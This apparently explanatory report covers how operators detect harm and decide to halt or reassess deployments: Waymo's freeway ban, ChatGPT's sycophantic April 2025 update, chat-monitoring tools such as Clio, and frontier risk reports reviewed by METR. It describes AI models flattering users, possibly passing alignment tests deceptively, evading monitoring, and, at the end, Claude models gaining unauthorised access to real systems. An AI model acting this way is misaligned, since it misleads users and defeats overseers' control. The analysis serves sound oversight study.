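| NHTSA | Investigate defects and order recalls | Inquiry into an earlier school-bus recall |

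The committee's quick restriction in May is a good example of a stop decision. The autumn response seems weaker, because incidents continued for more than five weeks before the state acted. Waymo may have had reasons to consider them unrelated, and Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the company called them "largely isolated incidents". But thousands of cars share the same software, so a fault in one is likely to recur in others that meet the same situation, while human drivers' mistakes are much less closely linked.

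### Why nobody had to wait for a collision

Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the autumn closed-lane incidents, but this is weak evidence that they were safe. Eleven incidents without an injury are compatible, at 95% confidence, with an injury risk as high as 24% per incident. The potential harm is also severe and irreversible, because a car moving at freeway speed can kill a construction worker on foot.

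The average crash rate would not have revealed the problem either. If all eleven incidents had injured somebody and Waymo had included them in its comparison, the reduction in injury crashes would have fallen from 82% to 81%.

The most important signal was that the incidents came after the company had supposedly fixed the problem. The DMV cited this when it explained the ban, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. Waymo's decision to reopen the freeways relied on the June update as a safeguard, so new incidents meant that the residual risk was probably higher than the company had assumed. Something similar may have happened with school buses. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software because cars that had stopped for a school bus could set off again too early, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). NHTSA is now investigating whether the update worked,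 since most of the known violations happened after Waymo had installed it.

Stopping a driverless service early could cause more injuries than it prevents if passengers switch to human drivers, who crash more often. That would be a strong argument against taking Waymo's cars off city streets. It is much weaker for freeways, the only roads California's restriction covered, because no published comparison shows that the cars are safer there.

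### What crash reports leave out

Companies that run driverless cars must report crashes to NHTSA under a standing order issued in 2021. They first had one day to report the most serious crashes, such as those involving a death or an airbag deployment. An amendment in June 2025 extended this to five days and let companies report many less serious crashes monthly. Five days is fast enough for studying crash patterns, but a company that learns its cars are driving towards road workers needs to act within hours.

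The order also covers only crashes, so a car that drives through a construction zone without hitting anything may never appear in the data. California has partly filled this gap. Since July 2026, its police have been able to issue a notice when they see a driverless car apparently break a traffic law, and the manufacturer must respond within 72 hours, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). Manufacturers must also report certain system failures and cases where a car gets stuck.

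### Indicators tied to a safety argument

Before releasing new software, Waymo checks it against a *safety case*, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the cars are safe enough to drive without a human. After release, it uses the crash comparison to test whether that process works. But crashes take a long time to accumulate, and they may not show which part of the argument was wrong.

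A *safety performance indicator* (SPI) is a metric with a threshold, tied to a particular claim in the safety case. UL 4600, a US safety standard for autonomous products, uses SPIs to check whether such claims stay true after release. SPIs can serve as leading indicators because a crossed threshold gives the company reason to doubt the claim even if nobody has crashed.

For example, suppose a safety case claims that cars wrongly enter no more than one in 10,000 freeway closures, and the fleet passes 2,000 closures a week. The company should expect at most one wrong entry every five weeks, on average. If cars entered three separate closures in one week, the claim would almost certainly be false, because that would happen by chance in only about one week in 900. Three cars following the same bad route into one closure would be weaker evidence. The company should count that as one failure, and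 at least one failure would occur by chance in 18% of weeks. It should still investigate at once, because the possible harm is severe.

The relevant measure of exposure to this hazard is the number of closures the cars encounter, not miles driven. A million miles on open freeways would provide little evidence about it, and a rise in incidents could simply mean there were more roadworks. Waymo has published the number of incidents but not the number of closures its cars handled correctly, so outsiders can't tell whether the June update reduced the failure rate.

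The same count would help decide when to reopen the freeways. According to Potter, the DMV wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards, but it has given no timetable. If "reliably" meant fewer than one wrong entry per 1,000 closures, Waymo would need about 3,000 closures in a row without a failure to show it. Waymo can still test on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel, but those cars may take a long time to encounter that many closures. Simulations and staged closures could supply the rest, provided they include whatever confused the cars in October.

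## Measuring harm to users of ChatGPT

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT that had done well in the company's tests and that trial users liked. It withdrew the update within days because the chatbot had become *sycophantic*: it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. Waymo can count crashes per mile, but nobody files a report when a chatbot encourages a bad decision, and the user may well enjoy the conversation. So OpenAI has to infer harm from ratings, chat transcripts and studies of users.

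### The tests before the release

The update changed GPT-4o, which was then ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI published two accounts of what went wrong. The second and fuller one, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes the checks it ran:

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat performance, personality and usefulness, on fixed sets of prompts | Generally good |
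| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus answers on topics such as suicide and health | Good enough to proceed |
| Expert spot checks | How the model comes across in conversation | Some testers said it "felt" slightly off |
| A/B test | Ratings, preferences and usage among a small group of users | Users seemed to like it |

None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. According to OpenAI, its expert testers didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style. But *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, reports that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the new version too eager to validate users and set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI trusted the A/B test over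 the testers, and later called this the wrong decision.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Staff monitored usage and feedback over the weekend, while users complained publicly that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses. On Sunday night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model in every conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. The faulty version was therefore in use for up to five days. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's first account of the incident, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

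Three days is quick for detecting a personality change that no test measured. But the complaints came from people who disliked the flattery, and people who believed it suffered more serious harm. In March, before this update, OpenAI's leaders had received puzzling emails from users who felt that ChatGPT understood them as nobody else had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. At the time, the company's investigators were searching chats for problems such as fraud and foreign influence operations, but not for psychological distress. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases in which people had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of those people were hospitalized and three died. These cases can't show how common such crises are or prove that the chatbot caused each one, but they are a reason to look for a problem that complaint counts miss.

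The rollback restored a version from late March that was also sycophantic. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged that the last couple of updates had made the chatbot too flattering, but the company didn't want to lose the March version's gains in maths, science and coding. OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as the default model in August. An operator that relies on rollback as a safeguard needs to test the version it would go back to.

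OpenAI responded by adding sycophancy tests to its release process and promising to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B results look good. It also promised to give testers' judgement more weight, let volunteers try some updates early and announce even subtle changes. The power to block a launch is the most important of these, but OpenAI didn't publish a threshold, so outsiders can't tell how serious a tester's doubts would have to be to block one.

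### Why users can approve of a harmful change

During training, a model writes answers, software scores them using several *reward signals*, and the training process makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

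The A/B test then judged the new version partly by the same ratings used to train it. A good result showed that the training had worked as designed, but was much weaker evidence that the model was better for people.

In a live-chat experiment, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that sycophantic replies raised people's ratings of the answers by 0.38 points and their stated likelihood of returning by 0.51 points. The replies also made people more convinced they were in the right and lowered their willingness to repair a conflict by 0.51 points. A company that tracked only ratings and likelihood of returning would have concluded that sycophancy was an improvement.

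An A/B test can also miss harm to a small group. Suppose OpenAI gives an update to 100,000 users, 70 of whom are vulnerable to delusions, and keeps another 100,000 on the old version. If the update harmed all 70 and they all switched from a thumbs-up to a thumbs-down, approval would fall by 0.07 percentage points. With an approval rate of about 60%, the two groups could easily differ by 0.4 points by chance alone. The actual drop would probably be smaller than 0.07 points, because some of the 70 would give the update a thumbs-up.

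How often users come back is just as ambiguous, since people return to a chatbot both because it is useful and because they have become dependent on it. Four employees told the New York Times that users of the April version were more likely to return daily. In October 2025, after OpenAI had released a safer model, the head of ChatGPT warned staff that the new model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo with a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. The memo gave staff a numerical target for usage, though it doesn't prove that OpenAI sacrificed safety for growth. Staff would need an equally specific limit on harm to balance that target.

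### What OpenAI counted in October 2025

OpenAI published its first estimates of how many users show signs of serious distress in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). It estimated that about 0.07% of users active in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, which was about 560,000 of ChatGPT's roughly 800 million weekly users at the time.

| Signs in the conversation | Share of weekly users | Number of people | Share of messages |
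|---|---|---|---|
| Possible mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
| Potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

The message figure for suicide is broader than the user figure because it includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without a plan. For emotional reliance, OpenAI looks for signs such as exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of real relationships, well-being or obligations. Some users appear in more than one row, so adding the rows would count them more than once.

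The figures also cover a single week. The total for a year could be anywhere from 560,000 people, if the same people showed signs of psychosis or mania every week, to 29 million, if they were different people every week. The true number is presumably in between, and OpenAI would have to follow accounts over time to find it.

None of these people has been diagnosed from the chat, and many would have been in distress even without ChatGPT. The rates help in deciding how much effort to put into safeguards, but they don't show how many people ChatGPT harmed or helped.

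OpenAI reported that clinicians agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time on whether the model's replies were desirable. They were not judging whether the users were ill. If they considered half the replies desirable, they would agree 50% of the time by chance, so the agreement is better than chance but modest.

Who does the grading also matters. In hard mental health conversations, clinicians found 39% fewer undesired replies from the October version of GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. On another hard set, an automated grader scored the October version as 92% compliant with OpenAI's guidelines, compared with 27% for the August version of GPT-5, an 89% drop in failures. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* had earlier reported that GPT-5 gave over 25% fewer poor replies in mental health emergencies than GPT-4o. Because the clinicians compared the October version with the older and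 apparently worse model, they might have been expected to find the larger improvement. Differences between the two sets of conversations may explain the gap. But OpenAI uses its written guidelines both to train the model and to track its performance, so the automated scores may have the same weakness as the thumbs-up ratings.

### When false alarms outnumber real cases

Rare conditions are hard to count because even a very accurate classifier wrongly flags many people when nearly everyone it examines is well. Suppose 700 of every million users (0.07%) show signs of psychosis or mania, and a classifier catches 90% of them. The table shows what it would report at three false-alarm rates (the share of unaffected users it wrongly flags).

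| False-alarm rate | Real cases flagged | False alarms | Apparent rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 630 | 100 | 0.07% |
| 0.1% | 630 | 999 | 0.16% |
| 1% | 630 | 9,993 | 1.06% |

In the middle row, the classifier is right about 99.9% of unaffected users, and yet most of its flags are wrong and the apparent rate is more than twice the true one. Analysts can correct for this if they know the error rates:

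true rate = (apparent rate − false-alarm rate) / (share of real cases caught − false-alarm rate)

But even a small uncertainty in the false-alarm rate can greatly change the estimated number of people affected. If analysts know only that the false-alarm rate is between 0.08% and 0.12%, the corrected rate could be anywhere from 0.05% to 0.09%, or between 380,000 and 740,000 of 800 million users.

OpenAI acknowledges the problem in a footnote, saying it has to tolerate some false positives to catch a useful share of real cases. It warns that the estimates may change materially, but doesn't give its classifiers' error rates or a range around its figures, so outsiders can't tell whether 0.07% is too high or too low.

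The company could narrow the range by having clinicians read the chats of 1,000 randomly chosen flagged users, which would show the share of correct flags to within about three percentage points. Missed cases are much harder to find because, in the example, only 70 of the 998,000 unflagged users would be missed cases, or about one in 14,000. Reviewers would therefore have to concentrate on chats that the classifier almost flagged.

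False alarms also make trends hard to see. If better safeguards halved the number of real cases in the middle row, the apparent rate would fall by only 19%. If OpenAI changes its definitions, as it expects to, the apparent rate could change even if users don't. Running the old and new classifiers on the same conversations for a few weeks would separate the effect of the new definitions from real changes in users.

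### What has appeared since

OpenAI does not appear to have published newer rates. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reported over 900 million weekly users in February. It also described plans to test the model in simulated long conversations and to let adults name a trusted contact to be notified if the user might need support. By September, ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026). If the old rates still held, 700,000 people a week would show signs of psychosis or mania, and 1.5 million would show signs of suicidal planning or intent. These figures are only illustrations, because both the model and its users have changed since 2025.

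Much of OpenAI's new work measures the model's replies. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card Addendum* confirms that tests for mental health and emotional reliance are now part of the company's pre-release review. MentalHealthBench, which OpenAI developed with more than 80 mental health experts, extends testing beyond emergencies to everyday problems such as difficult relationships. Such tests suit a product that changes often, because staff can run them before each update. But they measure how well a safeguard works, and the model's replies can improve without users being any better off.

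Outside groups have tested ChatGPT's safeguards. *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the child-safety organisation Common Sense Media found that ChatGPT for Teens failed in five key areas. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) describes a report that the system for warning parents did not work as intended. Parental alerts are easy to test regularly with dummy accounts.

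Hospitals can find cases that OpenAI can't. *"AI psychosis" appears rare but real* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a study at one large medical centre, where 61% of the patients with "AI psychosis" were having their first episode. Whether that share is unusually high depends on how common first episodes are among the centre's other psychosis patients. If it is unusually high, a classifier that relied on users mentioning a past diagnosis would miss most of the people at risk.

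### Finding patterns without reading the chats

A classifier finds only what somebody has told it to look for. Clio, a system from the AI company Anthropic, is designed to find unexpected patterns in conversations with its chatbot Claude, without staff having to read them. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe five steps:

1. A model extracts facts from each conversation, such as the topic and the language, and leaves out private details.
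2. Software turns the topic descriptions into lists of numbers that are close together when the meanings are similar, and groups nearby conversations into clusters.
3. A model reads a sample from each cluster and writes a title and summary, again without private details.
4. The system arranges thousands of clusters into a hierarchy, from broad subjects down to narrow ones.
5. Analysts explore the result as a map, which they can colour by language, growth or safety score.

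Clio also discards clusters with too few accounts or conversations, and another model removes any summary that still contains private information. In a test on nearly 20,000 artificial chats, Clio put 94% in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. Analysing 100,000 conversations cost about $49, cheap enough to do every day.

These protections do not guarantee privacy. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) examines how an attacker could extract private information from the summaries of a system like Clio. Anthropic also switches off two of the protections when it uses Clio for safety investigations, which lets a small number of authorised staff trace the results to accounts. This is reasonable, because nobody can use an anonymous summary to stop an abuser or help a person in danger. But users should know that both anonymous and traceable analyses exist.

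Clio has detected networks of accounts producing spam, even though no single conversation broke the rules. It has also shown that Anthropic's safety classifiers wrongly flagged CVs and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters, and often missed translations of sexually explicit material. Comparing two independent methods like this helps find a classifier's errors.

Clio is much less useful for rare harms. If the minimum cluster size is 50 conversations, a pattern that occurs in one conversation in 10,000 would produce about ten examples in a sample of 100,000, and Clio would discard them. A sample of 500,000 would produce about 50 examples, just enough to reach the minimum if Clio put them all in the same cluster, and would cost about $245. Tamkin and colleagues accept that Clio can't find rare but serious cases or prove that a behaviour is absent.

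*Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a different approach that OpenAI has tried, in which AI models search past chats for users whose mood gets worse and then work out whether ChatGPT did something wrong. Chats in which the user's mood got worse were about twice as likely as others to contain violations of OpenAI's rules for the model. This would be a good continuous check for errors that frustrate people, but it seems badly suited to detecting sycophancy, because a user may become steadily more cheerful as ChatGPT encourages them in a delusion.

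All of these methods only cover what happens in the chat. The text can show that ChatGPT suggested calling a friend, but usually not whether the user called. A user who stops writing may have recovered, switched to another chatbot or come to harm. Chat logs also can't show how the same person would have felt without the chatbot.

### Studies of the users themselves

Researchers have to ask people about their lives outside the chat, and they need a comparison group to learn what the chatbot causes. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran an early study of this kind, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). They asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined text or one of two voices with personal, non-personal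 or open-ended conversations.

People who spent more time with the chatbot ended the study lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. But the researchers didn't randomise the amount of time, so people who were becoming lonely for other reasons may have chatted more. Every group used a chatbot, so the study can't show whether using one is better than using none. The average participant spent only 5.3 minutes a day with the chatbot and the heaviest user spent 28, so the results reveal little about people who talk to ChatGPT for hours.

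A longer version of the New York Times story *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* reports that the study led researchers to suggest reminding users to take breaks. Some people at OpenAI thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough, and months passed before the company acted on the idea. Their criticism was partly fair, but a break reminder takes little work to add and is easy to remove, so it didn't need conclusive evidence.

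Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day, and blocked the main services in their browsers. Relative to the one-day group, people who stopped for 14 days became less lonely, by 0.10 standard deviations, and met more people in person. Two weeks after the trial, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations. The researchers found no significant effect on emotional state or broader well-being.

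This is the best evidence so far that everyday use of AI assistants can make people lonelier, even when they use them mainly for work and information. The effect is small. A difference of 0.10 standard deviations means that a random person from the two-week group would be less lonely than a random person from the one-day group about 53% of the time. Heavy daily users benefited no more than light users, which is a reason to doubt that the link with time in the earlier study was wholly causal.

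The trial also has weaknesses. In the two-week group, 86% completed the final survey, compared with 74% of the one-day group, which could bias the result if lonelier people were more or less likely to drop out. Zhao and colleagues reweighted the data to allow for this and got similar estimates. Participants also had to be willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which probably excluded some of the most dependent users.

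Results from other AI products may not apply to ChatGPT, because different products can have different effects. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) tested an AI tool designed to support students' mental health in a randomised trial over a university semester. Loneliness fell in both groups, and slightly faster among students with the tool. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, and found that sustained companionship predicted lower well-being about a year later. It covered a much longer period than the trials, but it did not randomise use, and only 439 of the original 1,182 people answered the second survey.

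### Which measures to run all the time

The studies take too long to guide a rollback. The trial by Zhao and colleagues ended in July 2026 and appeared in November, while the April 2025 update needed a decision within a weekend. On the other hand, no daily chart of chats would have revealed that people see more of their friends when they stop using AI. The following intervals seem reasonable for a chatbot of this size:

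| Measure | When to use it |
|---|---|
| Tests for sycophancy, distress and reliance | Before every update, including on the version kept for rollback |
| Complaints, and shares of users flagged for distress, by model version | Daily, and hourly just after a release |
| Clustering of conversations | Weekly, and after launches of new features |
| Clinicians' review of flagged and nearly flagged chats | Monthly, and whenever the classifier changes |
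| Surveys of a random sample of users | Quarterly |
| Randomised studies of loneliness, dependence and well-being | Yearly, and after major changes in the model's behaviour |

A person who describes a suicide plan needs help during that conversation, so for acute danger the model's reply and any alert to another person matter far more than a weekly rate. Human review may come too late. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that can't keep up with the disturbing messages it must review. The time between a flag and a response should therefore have its own threshold. For harms that build up over months, such as losing touch with friends, the surveys and trials matter more, because NIST found that incident logs don't capture these diffuse effects.

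OpenAI could also measure harm quickly with A/B tests. It already gives new versions to some users first, and it could keep a random group on the old version for several months and compare signs of distress as well as approval. It would need about 77,000 users in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the true rate from 0.07% to 0.14%, even with the classifier that raises false alarms for 0.1% of people. A short survey could detect a difference in loneliness of 0.10 standard deviations with about 1,600 replies from each group. Both samples would be a tiny fraction of ChatGPT's billion users, though low response rates could bias the survey.

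Random assignment also makes false alarms less of a problem, because they should be about equally common in both groups unless the update changes how people write. If the new version keeps users talking longer, for example, the classifier has more text that it could wrongly flag. Clinicians should therefore review flagged chats from both groups without knowing which version each user had.

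## Risk reports for the most capable AI models

OpenAI can roughly estimate how many ChatGPT users show signs of distress. Nobody can estimate the risk of an AI catastrophe that way, because there are no past events to count. A year without a catastrophe is also weak evidence about the next year, as the rare-event arithmetic in the worked example shows, and the models will have changed by then. Leading developers instead write an argument that the risk is acceptable, and revise it at intervals or when something changes. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, published an unusually detailed argument of this kind in August 2026. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, agreed with its conclusion about misaligned models (those that pursue goals their developers did not intend) but found the evidence inadequate.

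### What prompts a reassessment

The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, covers four threats. Two are that models could help people with chemical and biological weapons, one for known types and the other for new types. The others are sabotage by misaligned models and the automation of research at a speed that could threaten international security. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, not with each new model. The report analyses the residual risk from each threat.

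Anthropic must analyse an individual model separately between reports in two cases. The first is when it publicly releases a model that it judges significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed in public. The second is when it determines that a model used only by its staff could pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research. In the second case, which matters because a model can help build its successors long before its public release, Anthropic has 30 days to publish the analysis. But the 30 days start when Anthropic makes the determination, and the policy sets no deadline for making it.

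OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* rely more on triggering events than on a fixed schedule. The table uses the April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework and the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's. OpenAI has since begun rewriting its safety rules.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Report every three to six months | No fixed interval | Regular tests, with no fixed interval |
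| Capability gain | Separate analysis if a model is significantly more capable or riskier | Covers updates with unexpectedly large gains, and major advances in agents that only staff use | Alert thresholds set below the level of concern |
| New deployment | Separate analysis only if the model is significantly more capable or riskier | Every frontier model before external release, and major changes in how people can use an existing one | Safety case review before external release if the model has reached a critical level, and before some large internal deployments |
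| Incident | Not a listed trigger | Evidence that safeguards are failing prompts a review | Monitoring after release can lead to a revised safety case |
| Evidence | Tests of capabilities and behaviour, and the effectiveness of safeguards | Reports on capabilities and safeguards | Early-warning tests and a safety case |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership, advised by an internal safety group | Internal governance bodies |

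Google DeepMind's alert thresholds are the clearest attempt to link a test result to the time until the next test. The company tries to set each threshold low enough that a model will cross it before reaching a dangerous level, even if the next tests are some time away. A company that tests less often therefore needs a lower threshold.

At all three companies, the people who judge a model's risk work for the company that wants to release it. At Anthropic, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its public mission, normally receive the report only after the executives have approved it. The board and the trust must also approve the report if its case depends heavily on *marginal risk*, the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger other companies' models already create. Anthropic's policy requires external review only when a report covers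 a model past the threshold for automated AI research and has redactions that prevent outsiders from judging the risk. The trust can also request a review.

### The earlier compute-based intervals

Developers once decided when to test their models by how much *effective compute* had grown. This measure combines the computing power used to train a model with improvements in algorithmic efficiency, so tripling both multiplies effective compute by nine. Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, called for tests at every fourfold increase. OpenAI's draft framework of the same year used a twofold increase, and Google DeepMind's 2024 framework aimed for tests at every sixfold increase.

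Anthropic also had to repeat its tests after three months of improvements to an already trained model. In October 2024 it extended the interval to six months, because the shorter one had led teams to favour frequent testing over thorough testing and better methods.

A compute-based interval has the advantage of shortening automatically when progress speeds up. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, it quadruples in about seven and a half months. At 81-fold a year, which Anthropic's policy gives as an example of double that rate of progress, it quadruples in less than four months. A six-month calendar interval would stay the same. But better tools or more time to reason can also make a model more capable, and a measure based on training would not include these gains. The criterion "significantly more capable" does include them, though outsiders can't easily check whether a model meets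 it.

### What Anthropic claimed in August 2026

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes the company's models and safeguards as of 15 July. A commentary on the 186-page report by ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that the rating for misalignment rose from "very low" to "low". The earlier *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) called the risk from models deployed in summer 2025 "very low, but not fully negligible".

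The misalignment argument mainly concerns two models, Mythos 5 and an unreleased one called Model 2. It has eight main claims, most of which fall into three groups:

| Claims | What could make them false |
|---|---|
| The models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do harm without anyone noticing | A more capable model, or tests that underestimate the current one |
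| Severe hidden misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely, and the expected harm from other kinds is low | A change in training, or a model that behaves better when it thinks someone is testing it |
| Safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe if a model were misaligned | Gaps in monitoring, or a model that learns to avoid it |

The safeguards include software that reviews records of the models' actions, isolated environments for risky work, and reviews of code changes. Anthropic is least confident in these safeguards if a model has severe, hidden misalignment that affects everything it does, and considers them only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe in that case. It also acknowledges that models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, and that capabilities and behaviour might change suddenly as models grow.

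The report also shows that a rating can be wrong even when the model hasn't changed. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic retroactively worsened its rating for known types of chemical and biological weapons after disclosing an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the software that screens for dangerous requests. The gap lasted nearly twice as long as the six months allowed between reports. Regular reports are no substitute for testing the classifiers themselves.

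### Why METR agreed, and why that is only partly reassuring

In October, METR published its assessment, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

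They also saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, which made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This is a serious problem for anyone relying on the public report, because even a reader who allows for missing evidence can't tell whether it is favorable or unfavorable.

METR had reached a similar split verdict in May, when it reviewed what Anthropic's February report said about automated research (METR, 2026). Anthropic had surveyed some of its staff about how they used the model, and METR criticised the small sample and the framing of the questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR would probably have disagreed with the "very low" rating based on the report alone. It agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated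 research in any key field.

The next review of the same threat came in November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed an early-warning threshold. Anthropic had revised its main threshold for automated research on 8 July, a week before the date that the report covers. Under the new wording, the threshold is not crossed if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if it would be far slower without AI's help. Anthropic argues that the threshold should capture the start of a dramatic, self-reinforcing acceleration. That is sensible, but a company that redefines a threshold shortly before measuring against it should expect outsiders to be suspicious.

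METR had much better access for the November work. For the October review it saw only Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions. In November METR saw extensive private data, but according to its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. That may be a good reason, but the public still has to trust METR's reading of evidence that METR can't show.

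Some critics don't think METR deserves that trust. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. METR itself discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of them. METR's harsh criticism of the August report suggests that these ties have not silenced it. But Gyges is right about authority, because METR can criticise a rating but can't make Anthropic change it.

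### How long a low rating lasts

A risk rating that depends on a model's limited capabilities can become invalid as soon as those capabilities grow. As a hypothetical example, suppose there is a 5% chance that a model could cause a catastrophe if it tried, a 3% chance that it is misaligned in a way that would make it try, and a 40% chance that the safeguards would fail. If these probabilities are independent, the overall risk is 5% × 3% × 40%, or 0.06%.

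Now suppose a new model has a 90% chance of being capable enough, and nothing else changes. The risk rises to 1.08%, 18 times as high. To bring it back to 0.06%, the developer would have to cut the chance of safeguards failing from 40% to about 2%. In practice the increase could be larger, because a more capable model is probably also better at avoiding the safeguards.

How soon to repeat the assessment therefore depends on how close a model is to the dangerous level and how fast it is approaching:

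time left = doubling time × log₂(dangerous level / current level)

Suppose capability, measured on some suitable scale, doubles every four months, and tests show that a model would have to be eight times as capable to be dangerous. The developer then has three doublings, or a year, before its models reach that level. If the tests underestimate the model's capability by a factor of two, only eight months are left. If capability also starts doubling every three months, that falls to six.

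Anthropic's policy allows six months between reports and lets each one describe the situation as it stood up to 30 days before publication. The August report came out on the 14th, so a reader in early February 2027 could still be relying on a general assessment of the models made in July 2026. The company has to fill these gaps with its separate analyses of individual models.

Real capabilities also rise in jumps rather than smoothly. *Anthropic Risk Report*, another commentary on the August report, discusses such a jump between Mythos 5 and Model 2. When most of the increase comes with a new model, a developer learns more by assessing that model before staff rely on it than by shortening the calendar interval from six months to five.

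Capability tests are also becoming less useful. ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic's best task-based tests for automated research have *saturated*, meaning that models now score too high for the tests to show how much better one is than another. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) likewise find in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are getting harder to measure in public models. If nobody can measure the limits of a model's capabilities, the argument that it is safe because those capabilities are limited gets weaker, even if the model isn't yet dangerous.

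Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control, and that it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even for the next few months. A model that does well on alignment tests may be well behaved, or it may have learned in training to pass the tests. She wants companies to publish more of their evidence before anyone tries to audit them against a standard.

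METR (2026) considers periodic assessments of a whole company more promising than assessments of single models at release. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) piloted this approach by examining the risk from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over one month. A company-wide assessment can catch dangers that a release review would miss, such as an unreleased model with access to sensitive systems. Because these assessments are periodic, they still need triggers for an extra review when something changes between them.

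A higher risk rating would not automatically make Anthropic pause. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, discusses the criticism that the February 2026 rewrite of the policy abandoned the company's unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if it could not show that the risk was under control. Anthropic now commits to delay mainly when it has a clear lead with a highly capable model or when all its relevant competitors have strong safety measures. It argues that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. This concern is reasonable, but the resulting policy leaves a gap in the monitoring. If the rating rose to "high" while several companies were racing, the policy would require more analysis, and the board and trust would have to approve an argument from marginal risk, but Anthropic would not necessarily have to pause.

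### Incidents and staged reviews

Anthropic has reassessed its models after incidents, although its policy doesn't list them as a trigger. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models were taking part in cybersecurity tests and had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet.

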